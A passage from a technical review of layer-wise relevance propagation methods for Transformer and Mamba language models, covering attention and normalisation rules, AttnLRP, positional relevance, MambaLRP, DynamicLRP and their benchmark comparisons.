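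For normalisation, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent treatment of the division from a Taylor expansion. The derivation depends on expanding around zero and leaving out the bias term, so it doesn't prove that other treatments are wrong. The two constants are still used in later work, including *RelP* (2025) for language models and *HiLRP* (2026) for image models.

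The repair does not cover the whole network. According to *A Close Look*, the early implementations had no rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward networks, so they propagated relevance through these functions using ordinary gradients. GELU, for example, does not conserve relevance under Gradient × Input. When Mehri and colleagues removed a repair for such functions from an image model, their results fell by less than half a percent.

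### What the constants leave out

If the attention weights are treated as constants, the queries and keys that produced them get zero relevance. The rule can therefore show which vectors a head combined, but not why it attended to them.

In the example above, the repaired explanation in the right-hand column assigns all the relevance to the other two tokens and none to the attending token. Yet the entire output depends on the attending token. If its value were 0 instead of 1, both matching scores would be 0, the other two tokens would get equal weight, and the output would fall from 0.76 to 0.

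In self-attention, a token that receives no relevance as a query can still receive it through its value vector and its residual connection. In cross-attention, all of the head's relevance goes to the source sentence. The method cannot score the neurons inside the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues object that the method stops the flow of relevance at the softmax instead of solving the problem, and in 2024 they proposed rules that send relevance to queries and keys.

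For word scores, the omission may be worth accepting. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compared both approaches with leave-one-out on BERT. For SST-2 sentences, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with the 2024 rules. For the longer IMDB movie reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

Treating the standard deviation as a constant has a similar drawback. A word that adds a very large value to one feature raises the standard deviation, which shrinks all the other features. This can change the prediction, but the word gets no relevance for that effect.

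### Comparing the total with the output

Ali and colleagues first tested whether the repaired relevance scores sum to the model's output score. They used a text Transformer trained on SST-2 and a graph Transformer trained to recognise handwritten digits from image patches, and plotted each output score against the sum of its input relevances. With both repairs, the points lay close to the diagonal. The researchers attribute the remaining differences to biases.

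The sums for Gradient × Input were far from the outputs. On the digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs, so a higher score for a digit tended to come with a lower total relevance. One therefore can't read these relevances as shares of the output.

The good result for the repaired method doesn't hold for every model. Mehri and colleagues measured the difference between output and total relevance on seven image Transformers, using 100 images. It averaged 216 for the repaired 2022 method and 8.3 for Gradient × Input. Most of the 216 came from one small model with a difference of 1,233, but the 2022 method had the larger difference on all seven. Gradient × Input can have a small difference without conserving relevance, because if its total collapses to nearly zero, the difference can't be much larger than the output. A difference of 1,233, however, means that the repaired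 scores could add up to many times the output. When Mehri and colleagues also repaired the activation functions and other products and counted the biases as recipients of relevance, the difference was zero on all seven models.

### Adding and removing words

The main experiments test how well the relevance scores rank the inputs. In the activation test, the researchers replace every word of a text with a placeholder for unknown words, then restore the words one by one, starting with the most relevant. They record the probability of the correct class after each step and report the area under the curve, so a higher number is better. Seven of the nine datasets contain text. The other two contain molecules and the handwritten digits, and for these they add parts of a graph instead of words.

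| Dataset | Gradient × Input | Attention repair only | Normalisation repair only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Movie-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
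| Dialogue, sentiment | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Dialogue, emotion | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| Molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

The method with both repairs performed best on all nine datasets, ahead of every attention-based method tested. On SST-2, a random order scored 0.664, attention rollout 0.713, and Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method 0.821.

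The pruning test replaces the words with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures the squared change in the model's output scores, so a lower number is better. On SST-2, Gradient × Input scored 2.10. The attention repair lowered this to 2.02, the normalisation repair to 1.78, and the two together to 1.56. Both tests give the model texts full of placeholders, unlike its normal input, but this applies equally to all the methods.

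### Which breach mattered more

Repairing normalisation helped more than repairing attention in these experiments. Averaged over the nine datasets, the area under the activation curve rose by 0.009 with the attention repair, 0.049 with the normalisation repair and 0.055 with both. On its own, the normalisation repair improved all 18 results, while the attention repair improved 12 and made five worse, including the activation result on IMDB and the pruning result for sentiment in tweets.

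Adding the attention repair to the normalisation repair still improved all 18 results, though usually only slightly. On SST-2, it helped most in the pruning test, where it lowered the error by 0.22 with the normalisation repair and by 0.08 without it.

Mehri and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in an image Transformer. They deleted image regions in order of relevance and scored the resulting loss of accuracy (higher is better). With all their repairs, the score was 71.7. It fell to 65.2 without the attention repair and to 49.9 without the normalisation repair, but only to 61.2 without either. Repairing attention but not normalisation was therefore worse than repairing neither. Perhaps the two errors partly offset each other, since one can add relevance where the other removes it, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

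Normalisation probably does its damage by changing the words' relevance relative to one another, not directly through the size of the loss. If every word kept exactly one part in 100,000 of its relevance, the words would stay in the same order and neither test's result would change. Relative relevance can change, for example, when large positive and negative relevances within a word cancel and leave a small remainder.

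The digits show that a method can rank inputs well even when its relevance totals are wrong. The totals of Gradient × Input were almost anticorrelated with the output, yet its activation score was 0.942, compared with 0.948 for the repaired method. The experiments are good evidence for the two rules, but they don't show that the rules work because they conserve relevance.

Larger language models show a bigger gap. Achtibat and colleagues tested LLaMa 2 with 7 billion parameters by removing words in both orders and measuring the area between the two curves. On IMDB, Gradient × Input scored 0.12, the 2022 method scored 1.72, and a random order scored −0.01. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, Gradient × Input scored 0.18 and the 2022 method 7.85.

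The exception was Mixtral 8x7b, a model that sends each token to a few of its feed-forward networks. In a question-answering task, the token ranked most relevant was part of the correct answer 56% of the time with Gradient × Input and 50% with the 2022 method. The two repairs of 2022 do not cover the second softmax, which Mixtral uses to choose the networks, or the products inside those networks.

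### Names in movie reviews

Ali and colleagues also used their method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after it was trained on SST-2. They explained the difference between the positive and negative output scores and collected the relevance of every personal name in the reviews.

They found no consistent difference between female and male names, but some individual names had strong effects. "Lee", "Barry" and "Coen" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, while "Chan", "Saddam Hussein" and "Castro" were among those that pushed it most strongly towards negative. The researchers argue that relevance separates the effect of a name from the effect of the words around it, which counting names in positive and negative reviews can't do.

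The separation is incomplete because a name can also change how strongly the model attends to other words, and the method assigns the name no relevance for that. Replacing one name with another in the same review would measure the full effect. Ali and colleagues chose not to rely on artificial test sentences because a model can behave unpredictably on text unlike its training data, but swapping names in a real review would largely avoid that problem.

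## 2024–2025: Passing relevance through attention weights, positions and state-space layers

The 2022 rules treat attention weights as constants, so they can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. A user can then score the neurons inside queries and keys, and a word can receive relevance for directing attention to another word.

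### Half to each factor

AttnLRP applies the half-and-half rule to both matrix products in an attention head, queries times keys and attention weights times values. Take an output coordinate $O_{ip} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_{jp}$. The epsilon rule first divides its relevance among the terms of the sum, and each term then gives half to the weight and half to the value:

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{2\, O_{ip}}\; R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{2\, O_{ip}}\; R(O_{ip})$$

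Without the 2 in the denominator, weights and values would together receive twice the relevance of the output.

The half-and-half rule did no better than chance when Arras and colleagues deleted words from movie reviews in 2019. It works better here, possibly because in an LSTM the rule halves the memory's relevance again at every word, while a Transformer has a fixed number of layers and relevance can bypass the products in each layer through the residual connections. The rule also has critics, including You and colleagues, who object that its result depends on how one writes the formula.

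Some feed-forward networks, such as those in LLaMa 2, also multiply one set of neurons by another, and AttnLRP again gives half the relevance to each set. Otherwise it uses familiar rules. It applies the epsilon rule to weighted sums, passes relevance unchanged through activation functions, and handles normalisation in a way equivalent to the 2022 approach of treating the standard deviation as constant.

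### The softmax rule

The attention weights now have relevance, which has to pass through the softmax to reach the scores. Let $x_i$ be the scores, $s_i$ the softmax outputs and $R'_i$ the relevance that arrives at each output. The rule is

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

This rule is Gradient × Input applied to a single layer. The derivative of output $s_j$ with respect to score $x_i$ is $s_i(1 - s_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-s_i s_j$ otherwise. Multiplying it by $x_i/s_j$ gives the fraction of output $j$'s relevance that goes to score $i$, which is $x_i(1 - s_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-x_i s_i$ otherwise. Adding up the relevance that score $i$ receives from all outputs gives the rule.

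Suppose there are two scores, and the first output has relevance 1 and the second has relevance 0. The table shows the result for four pairs of scores.

| Scores | Softmax outputs | Relevance of the scores | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.24 and 0 | 0.76 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.36 and −0.12 | 0.76 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0 and −2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0 and 0.24 | 0.76 |

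The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is always 2 here, so its outputs are the same in every row. The rule absorbs about three quarters of the relevance in each row. The remaining quarter can go entirely to the first score or entirely to the second, depending on the constant added to both.

This shift can come from a bias in the keys, which adds the same amount to every attention score for a given query. That changes the relevance of the keys, but the bias absorbs the difference when relevance passes from the keys to the hidden states, so the word scores stay the same. If the shift instead comes from a component that all the hidden states share, no bias absorbs it, and the rule moves relevance from some words to others even though the shift has no effect on the attention weights.

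### Is the lost relevance a bias?

Achtibat and colleagues defend the softmax's absorption of relevance by pointing out that its output is nonzero even when all its inputs are zero. With $N$ positions, each then gets a weight of $1/N$, which the inputs don't account for. They compare this to the bias of a linear layer, which also absorbs relevance under the epsilon rule.

Two alternatives to AttnLRP force the softmax to conserve relevance. One divides the bias's share equally among the scores, and the other passes each output's relevance unchanged to its score. On LLaMa 2, these alternatives produced relevances of about $\pm 10^{15}$ and maps that looked like random noise, while AttnLRP kept relevances between −4 and 4. The values grow so large because both alternatives can give relevance to a score close to zero, and the next step divides by that score.

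This is a good reason not to force conservation, but the bias argument justifies only part of what the rule absorbs. In the example, zero scores would give a weight of 0.5, which is 57% of the actual 0.88, while the rule absorbs 76%. The gap is larger in long texts. Suppose a head has 1,000 positions, and one has a score of 11.5 while the others have 0. That position gets an attention weight of 0.99, compared with 0.001 if all scores were zero. The rule still absorbs 88% of the relevance, although the score is responsible for nearly all of the weight. Achtibat and colleagues note that their bias term also contains the error of the linear approximation, and in this case that error makes up almost all of the term.

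Less relevance passes through the softmax as attention gets sharper, because the softmax curve flattens. Inside an attention head, some relevance still gets through because half of it goes to the values. A softmax at the end of a network has no such second path, so propagation starts from the logits.

The small attention head from the discussion of conservation shows how the rules work together. Its attending token has the value 1, its attended tokens have the values 1 and −1, and its output is 0.762.

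| | Constant attention weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---:|---:|
| First attended token | 0.881 | 0.493 |
| Second attended token | −0.119 | −0.007 |
| Attending token | 0 | 0.105 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0 | 0.171 |
| Total | 0.762 | 0.762 |

The attending token now has some relevance, but only a 14% share, even though the whole output depends on it. The second attended token has almost none because its negative value and its positive effect on the attention weights nearly cancel.

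### How well AttnLRP ranked words

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMa 2 and Mixtral in the same way as the 2022 method, and added a third language model, Flan-T5-XL. For LLaMa 2, the table shows the area between the two deletion curves, based on 4,000 texts per task. For Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL, it shows the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token was part of the answer.

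| Method | LLaMa 2, movie reviews | LLaMa 2, next word | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86% | 88% |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP had the best result in every column, tying for first on Flan-T5. On another measure, the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the answer, it scored 0.72 on Mixtral, below the 0.83 of AtMan, a method that changes the attention scores and observes the output. The answer test assumes that a model uses only the answer itself, which the researchers admit is not entirely accurate.

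Another experiment replaced the 2022 rules with the new ones step by step, and much of the gain came from the rules for parts of the model other than attention. On the movie reviews, the new attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09, and the half-and-half rule in the feed-forward networks raised it to 2.50. On Mixtral, accuracy rose from 50% to 70% with the attention rules, to 78% with the feed-forward rule and to 96% with rules for the softmax that selects the feed-forward networks. Flan-T5 lacks the components that these last two sets of rules handle, and its accuracy rose by only a few points.

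The feed-forward result seems to contradict the LSTM experiments, where giving all the relevance to the signal worked far better than splitting it equally. But an LSTM gate lies between 0 and 1 and only regulates the signal. In LLaMa 2, the factor that the 2022 approach would hold constant can be any size, so it can carry as much information as the other factor.

For image Transformers, the attention rules made little difference. On one model, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and treating attention weights as constant scored 6.06 when both methods used the same noise-reducing rule in the linear layers. The researchers suggest not propagating relevance through the softmax in image Transformers when speed matters.

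An AttnLRP explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, but it needs a lot of memory. On four 40 GB GPUs, methods that change one token at a time could explain a 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 with 4,096 tokens of context, but LRP ran out of memory.

### Positions as inputs

Attention alone does not account for word order, so Transformers use position encodings. Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to the word embedding $E_i$. Many newer ones, including LLaMA, use rotary encoding, which multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix in every layer. The rotation angles grow with position, so the attention score for two words depends on the distance between them.

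Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier methods ignored the relevance of these encodings. When a model adds the two vectors, the position vector contributes to the sum, and a method that reports only the embedding's share loses the rest. Their rule for each coordinate is the epsilon rule:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\; R(P_i + E_i)$$

Rotary encoding is a different case. Earlier rules treat the rotation as a fixed weight, so they lose no relevance but give all of it to the content of the query or key. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation matrix as an input and apply AttnLRP's product rule. Half the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to its rotation matrix. This happens in every layer $k$, and each layer has its own place to collect position relevance, $P_{i,k}$. The final score of token $i$ is

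$$R_i = \sum_d R(E_i)_d^+ + \sum_k \sum_d R(P_{i,k})_d^+$$

where the plus sign means that negative relevances count as zero. The argument for the method begins with conservation, but this last step gives it up. It also means that no word can have a negative score, so the method can't identify words that count against a prediction.

They used the activation and pruning tests of Ali and colleagues. The table shows the activation results for two LLaMa models, measured by the area under the probability curve (higher is better) and the error in the model's output scores (lower is better).

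| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Positions only | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMa 2 7B, movie reviews | Area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | Error | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMa 3 8B, multiple choice | Area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | Error | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMa 3 8B, next word | Area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| | Error | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. For a third model, Tiny-LLaMa, the paper's table shows a 39% lower error with the full method and a 51.41% lower error with positions alone, but the paper's text gives the 51.41% figure for the full method.

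Position relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that it is an important signal. But in a rotary model, the product rule gives the rotation exactly half of the rotated query's or key's relevance. Position relevance is therefore a copy of query and key relevance, collected at every layer, so its performance does not necessarily show that position mattered more than content.

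Collecting positive relevance separately in each layer seems to matter a good deal. Without it, the area on the movie reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. A useful control would be to collect the positive relevance of queries and keys at every layer without treating positions as inputs. If that worked equally well, the improvement would have little to do with positions.

The final score also assigns relevance from a late layer to the token at that position, although the hidden state there contains information from other tokens. AttnLRP would trace that relevance further back toward the input.

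### The hidden state of a state-space model

Transformers compare every position with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this by returning to a recurrent hidden state. Mamba, a well-known example, updates its state and output as follows:

$$h_t = A_t\, h_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t$$

Neither equation contains a tanh, and both are weighted sums when $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are fixed. But Mamba computes these parameters from the current input, so what it stores and discards depends on that input.

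Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, used the approach of 2022 to find the operations in Mamba where Gradient × Input does not conserve relevance. There are three:

| Operation | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function $y = x\,\sigma(x)$ | The second factor also changes with $x$, which adds relevance | Hold $\sigma(x)$ constant |
| State update and output | $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input | Hold all three constant |
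| Gate $y = z_A z_B$ after the state-space layer | Relevance doubles | Give half to each factor |

With the parameters held constant, the epsilon rule divides the hidden state's relevance between the old state and the new input. For example, when a single coordinate has $h_{t-1} = 4$, $A_t = 0.5$ and $B_t x_t = 3$, the new state is $0.5 \times 4 + 3 = 5$. If its relevance is also 5, the old state receives 2 and the input receives 3. The old state also receives relevance from its own output, $y_{t-1}$.

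An early input's share shrinks with the product of the $A_t$ between it and the end, as it does with the forget gates of an LSTM. The fix is in effect the signal-take-all rule, with $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as gates. Like that rule, it assigns no relevance to words that only determine whether Mamba stores another word.

For the gate after the state-space layer, the researchers considered signal-take-all as well, but half-and-half worked better. They measured this on SST-2 movie-review sentences, using the area between the two deletion curves:

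| Version of the method | Score |
|---|---:|
| All three repairs | 1.978 |
| Activation function not repaired | 1.943 |
| Gate not repaired | 1.721 |
| Gate held constant | 1.577 |
| State-space parameters not repaired | 0.577 |

The state-space repair is by far the most important. The two rows for the gate are more surprising, because holding the gate constant restores conservation but did worse than leaving the doubled relevance alone. The same happened on images.

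MambaLRP outperformed the other methods on all the text datasets and model sizes tested. On SST-2 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, it scored 1.248, compared with 0.961 for a version of LRP with only the 2022 normalisation rule, 0.626 for a method based on Mamba's implicit attention, and −0.106 for Gradient × Input. The word scores added up approximately to the output, and biases accounted for the difference.

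Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to check how a model finds a number hidden in irrelevant text. One text began with an instruction to pass the key to room 6300 and later contained the sentence "The pass key is 6300". The model gave the right number, which an accuracy test would count as a success, but the relevance scores pointed to the room number, so the model may have found the answer in the wrong place. Changing the room number and running the model again would show whether the scores were right.

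In another experiment, the Mamba model with 130 million parameters continued texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were thousands of tokens back. When the model wrote the release year of an album, for instance, earlier dates in the text had high relevance. This suggests that a fixed-size hidden state can keep usable information over long distances.

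### AttnLRP in one gradient pass

An early version of LXT, the toolbox released with AttnLRP, computed relevance explicitly in each layer by replacing the backward calculation throughout the network. LXT's documentation describes this version as slow.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that the `detach()` shortcut of 2022 also works for AttnLRP. The softmax needs no change, since its rule is already Gradient × Input. For each product, one writes

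$$\hat z = 0.5\, z_a z_b + \big[0.5\, z_a z_b\big]_{\texttt{detach()}}$$

The value of the product stays the same, but the second half doesn't contribute to the gradient. The derivative with respect to $z_a$ is therefore $0.5\, z_b$ instead of $z_b$, and multiplying it by $z_a$ gives half the product's relevance. MambaLRP uses the same technique for its gate.

Multiplying any hidden state by its modified gradient gives the relevance of each of its neurons. This version ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

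*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the shortcut outside language, to forecasting models, and averages the absolute relevance over many samples to get one score per input.

### Rules for basic operations

Someone still has to find where to apply the rules in each new architecture. LXT supports a short list of model families and needs a modified copy of each model. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) try to remove this work with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. PyTorch already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows that graph backwards.

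The graph doesn't store everything LRP needs. For a sum $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues backwards until it reaches an operation that did store its values. It then uses those values to recompute $a$ and $b$, divides the relevance and passes it down the path it has already explored.

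When residual connections make two such searches wait for each other, the program lets the placeholders search ahead before it continues in the normal order. The total running time still grows in proportion to the size of the graph, as in an ordinary backward pass.

DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 models, including GPT-2, Llama, Mamba and several image and audio networks. Of the 25 operations not covered, 24 were of a single type in Mamba.

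This figure counts every operation that has a rule, whether or not the rule is good. For addition, which includes every residual connection, the paper suggests dividing relevance according to absolute size. Bach and colleagues had used this division as a counterexample in 2015 because it hides opposing evidence.

It is also hard to infer a basic operation's purpose from its type. A multiplication may apply a gate, update a memory or rescale a vector, and MambaLRP treats gating differently from the other two. A program that records each of these only as a multiplication can't make this distinction unless the user specifies it.

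In the accuracy tests, DynamicLRP did about as well as specialised software. The most relevant token was in the labelled answer for 93.70% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.06% with Flan-T5-large. On an image Transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's deletion score of 1.46 and ran faster (9.74 iterations per second against 6.02), but used more memory (1.6 gigabytes against 0.96). Gradient × Input ran at 59.89 iterations per second and scored close to zero. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP was slower than the established toolbox Zennit, at 21.79 iterations per second against 29.41.

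The image Transformer comparison left out the softmax, so it didn't test AttnLRP's most disputed rule. Lee and Millan Arias counted Mamba's operations but didn't include it in the accuracy tests, so their results don't show whether general rules can replace MambaLRP's manual repairs.

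## 2025: Testing word scores on language models

AttnLRP and LRP with constant attention weights can give the same word quite different scores, and most earlier comparisons of the two relied on deleting words. In 2025, two studies used other standards. One checked whether the scores point to the subject of a verb, and the other whether they agree with leave-one-out. On BERT, AttnLRP did better than constant attention weights in the grammar test but agreed much less with leave-one-out on one of the two datasets.

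### The subject as the known answer

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras and colleagues tested explanations on about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences, using two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. Every sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets these sentences wrong, so a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the model used the subject.

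A program that analyses grammar identified the subject of each verb. BERT fills in a blank in place of the verb using the words on both sides, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 use only the words before the verb. The models chose the right verb form in 92% to 97% of the sentences, and the researchers evaluated explanations only for the sentences they got right.

As in Hao's study of LSTMs, the quantity being explained is the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. In this example, it is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

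Suppose a method gives "The" a score of 1, "keys" 3, "to" 0.5, "the" 0.5 and "cabinet" −1, for a logit difference of 4. The table shows this explanation's results on the study's four metrics, before and after swapping the scores of "The" and "keys".

| Metric | What it measures | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Top two | Whether the subject has one of the two highest scores | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | One divided by the subject's rank | 1 | 0.5 |
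| Relevance share | The subject's share of all positive relevance | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sign accuracy | The share of tokens with the expected sign, which is positive for the subject and zero or negative for the rest | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Sign accuracy was a poor metric. Random scores reached 0.50, Gradient × Input reached 0.50 to 0.61, and every other method did worse than random. Arras and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect the sign to switch between the subject and the other words.

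### A different winner for each model family

The other three metrics mostly agree within each model family. These are the average reciprocal ranks:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, constant attention | AttnLRP | Gradient length | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
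| GPT-2 Small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama 3, but on GPT-2 it came third, behind ALTI-Logit and constant attention weights. Constant attention weights did slightly better than ALTI-Logit there when measured by relevance share. The length of the gradient was competitive on BERT but close to random on Llama 3. The researchers did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which normalises at a different point in each layer.

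They can't explain why the ranking changes, since most components of the three architectures are similar. One difference is that Llama's feed-forward networks multiply two sets of neurons, and the half-and-half rule for these products had already helped AttnLRP on LLaMa 2. But neither BERT nor GPT-2 has such products, so this difference can't explain why AttnLRP beat constant attention weights on one of them and lost on the other. Changing one rule at a time on each model would help narrow down the cause.

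The study also corrects the ALTI-Logit results of 2023. Ferrando and colleagues had taken the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. Fixing this error improves the method's reciprocal rank on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81, a larger change than most of the gaps between methods in the table.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. tested how well LRP approximates leave-one-out. They used BERT base models trained to classify SST-2 movie-review sentences and the longer IMDB reviews. For each token, they blocked all attention to it and measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They correlated these changes with each method's scores within each text, then averaged the correlations across texts.

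They also ran the deletion test in both orders. A larger area between the two curves means a better ranking. On IMDB, they removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save time.

| Method | SST-2, correlation | SST-2, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
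| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

AttnLRP had the higher deletion score on SST-2 despite its lower correlation. On IMDB, both LRP methods scored about twice as high as leave-one-out in the deletion test. A method can therefore differ from leave-one-out and still rank words better, at least when the test removes many words together.

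To find where the two LRP methods diverge, the researchers started with AttnLRP and treated the attention weights as constant in some of BERT's twelve layers. The table shows the resulting correlations with leave-one-out.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| First three | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| First six | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| First nine | 0.41 | 0.30 |
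| Last three | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Last six | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Last nine | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| All twelve | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. conclude that constant attention weights help most in the middle and later layers. This is true for SST-2, where layer 10 gave the largest gain of any single layer, from 0.22 to 0.32. But on IMDB, switching only the last three layers lowered the correlation, and the best result kept AttnLRP's rules in those layers. The differences on IMDB are small, so the evidence for a general pattern across layers comes only from SST-2.

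### Is the softmax to blame?

The researchers see AttnLRP's softmax rule as a major source of error and suggest two reasons. First, a softmax gives every position some weight even if the scores contain no evidence, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over words that don't matter. Second, the rule uses the slope at the current scores. If several scores are large and similar, attention looks flat and the slope is little help in predicting what would happen if one of the words were removed.

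The point about even spreading doesn't fit the rule, which multiplies by the score. If all scores are zero, they receive no relevance and the softmax absorbs all the relevance that reaches it. Words can still receive relevance through their value vectors, but constant attention weights send even more relevance along that path. The argument about slopes is more plausible, and it matches the earlier finding that the rule can absorb most of the relevance when attention is very sharp.

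The experiment can't separate the effects of the softmax rule and the product rule, because switching to constant attention weights changes both. The values then receive all of a head's relevance instead of half, and nothing reaches the softmax. A version that gives half to the values and drops the other half would test the softmax rule on its own.

### One function, two explanations

You and colleagues also criticise the half-and-half rule because it can give different word scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, $x = 2$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, so the output is 24. It can multiply $x$ by $a$ first or $a$ by $b$ first:

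| Method | Grouping | $x$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half-and-half | $(xa)b$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half-and-half | $x(ab)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | Either | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Each product between the output and an input halves the relevance that input receives. So $x$ receives a quarter of the output in $(xa)b$, where it goes through two products, and half in $x(ab)$, where it goes through one. Under both groupings, the relevances of the three inputs add up to the output, 24. Treating the expression as one product of three factors would give each input 8, however the network groups them.

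Linear attention omits the softmax that ordinary attention applies between its two matrix products, so a program can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. In the first order, the values get half the relevance and the queries and keys get a quarter each. In the second, the queries get half and the keys and values get a quarter each.

The researchers trained a small linear-attention network to recognise handwritten digits and explained its predictions using both orders. The two versions had the same weights and predictions, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistency alone does not make a method accurate.

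The signal-take-all rule avoids the grouping problem as long as the user never changes which factor is the signal. If $x$ is the signal, it gets all 24 in both groupings.

The objection is also weaker when one word supplies several factors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input of 3 that produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15. Their product is 180, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. Gradient × Input counts the effect twice and gives 360, while halving the relevance at the product gives the correct 180. Similarly, if one word supplied $x$, $a$ and $b$, its total would be 24 with either grouping. The half-and-half rule and leave-one-out disagree when the factors come from different words.

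### Words that can replace each other

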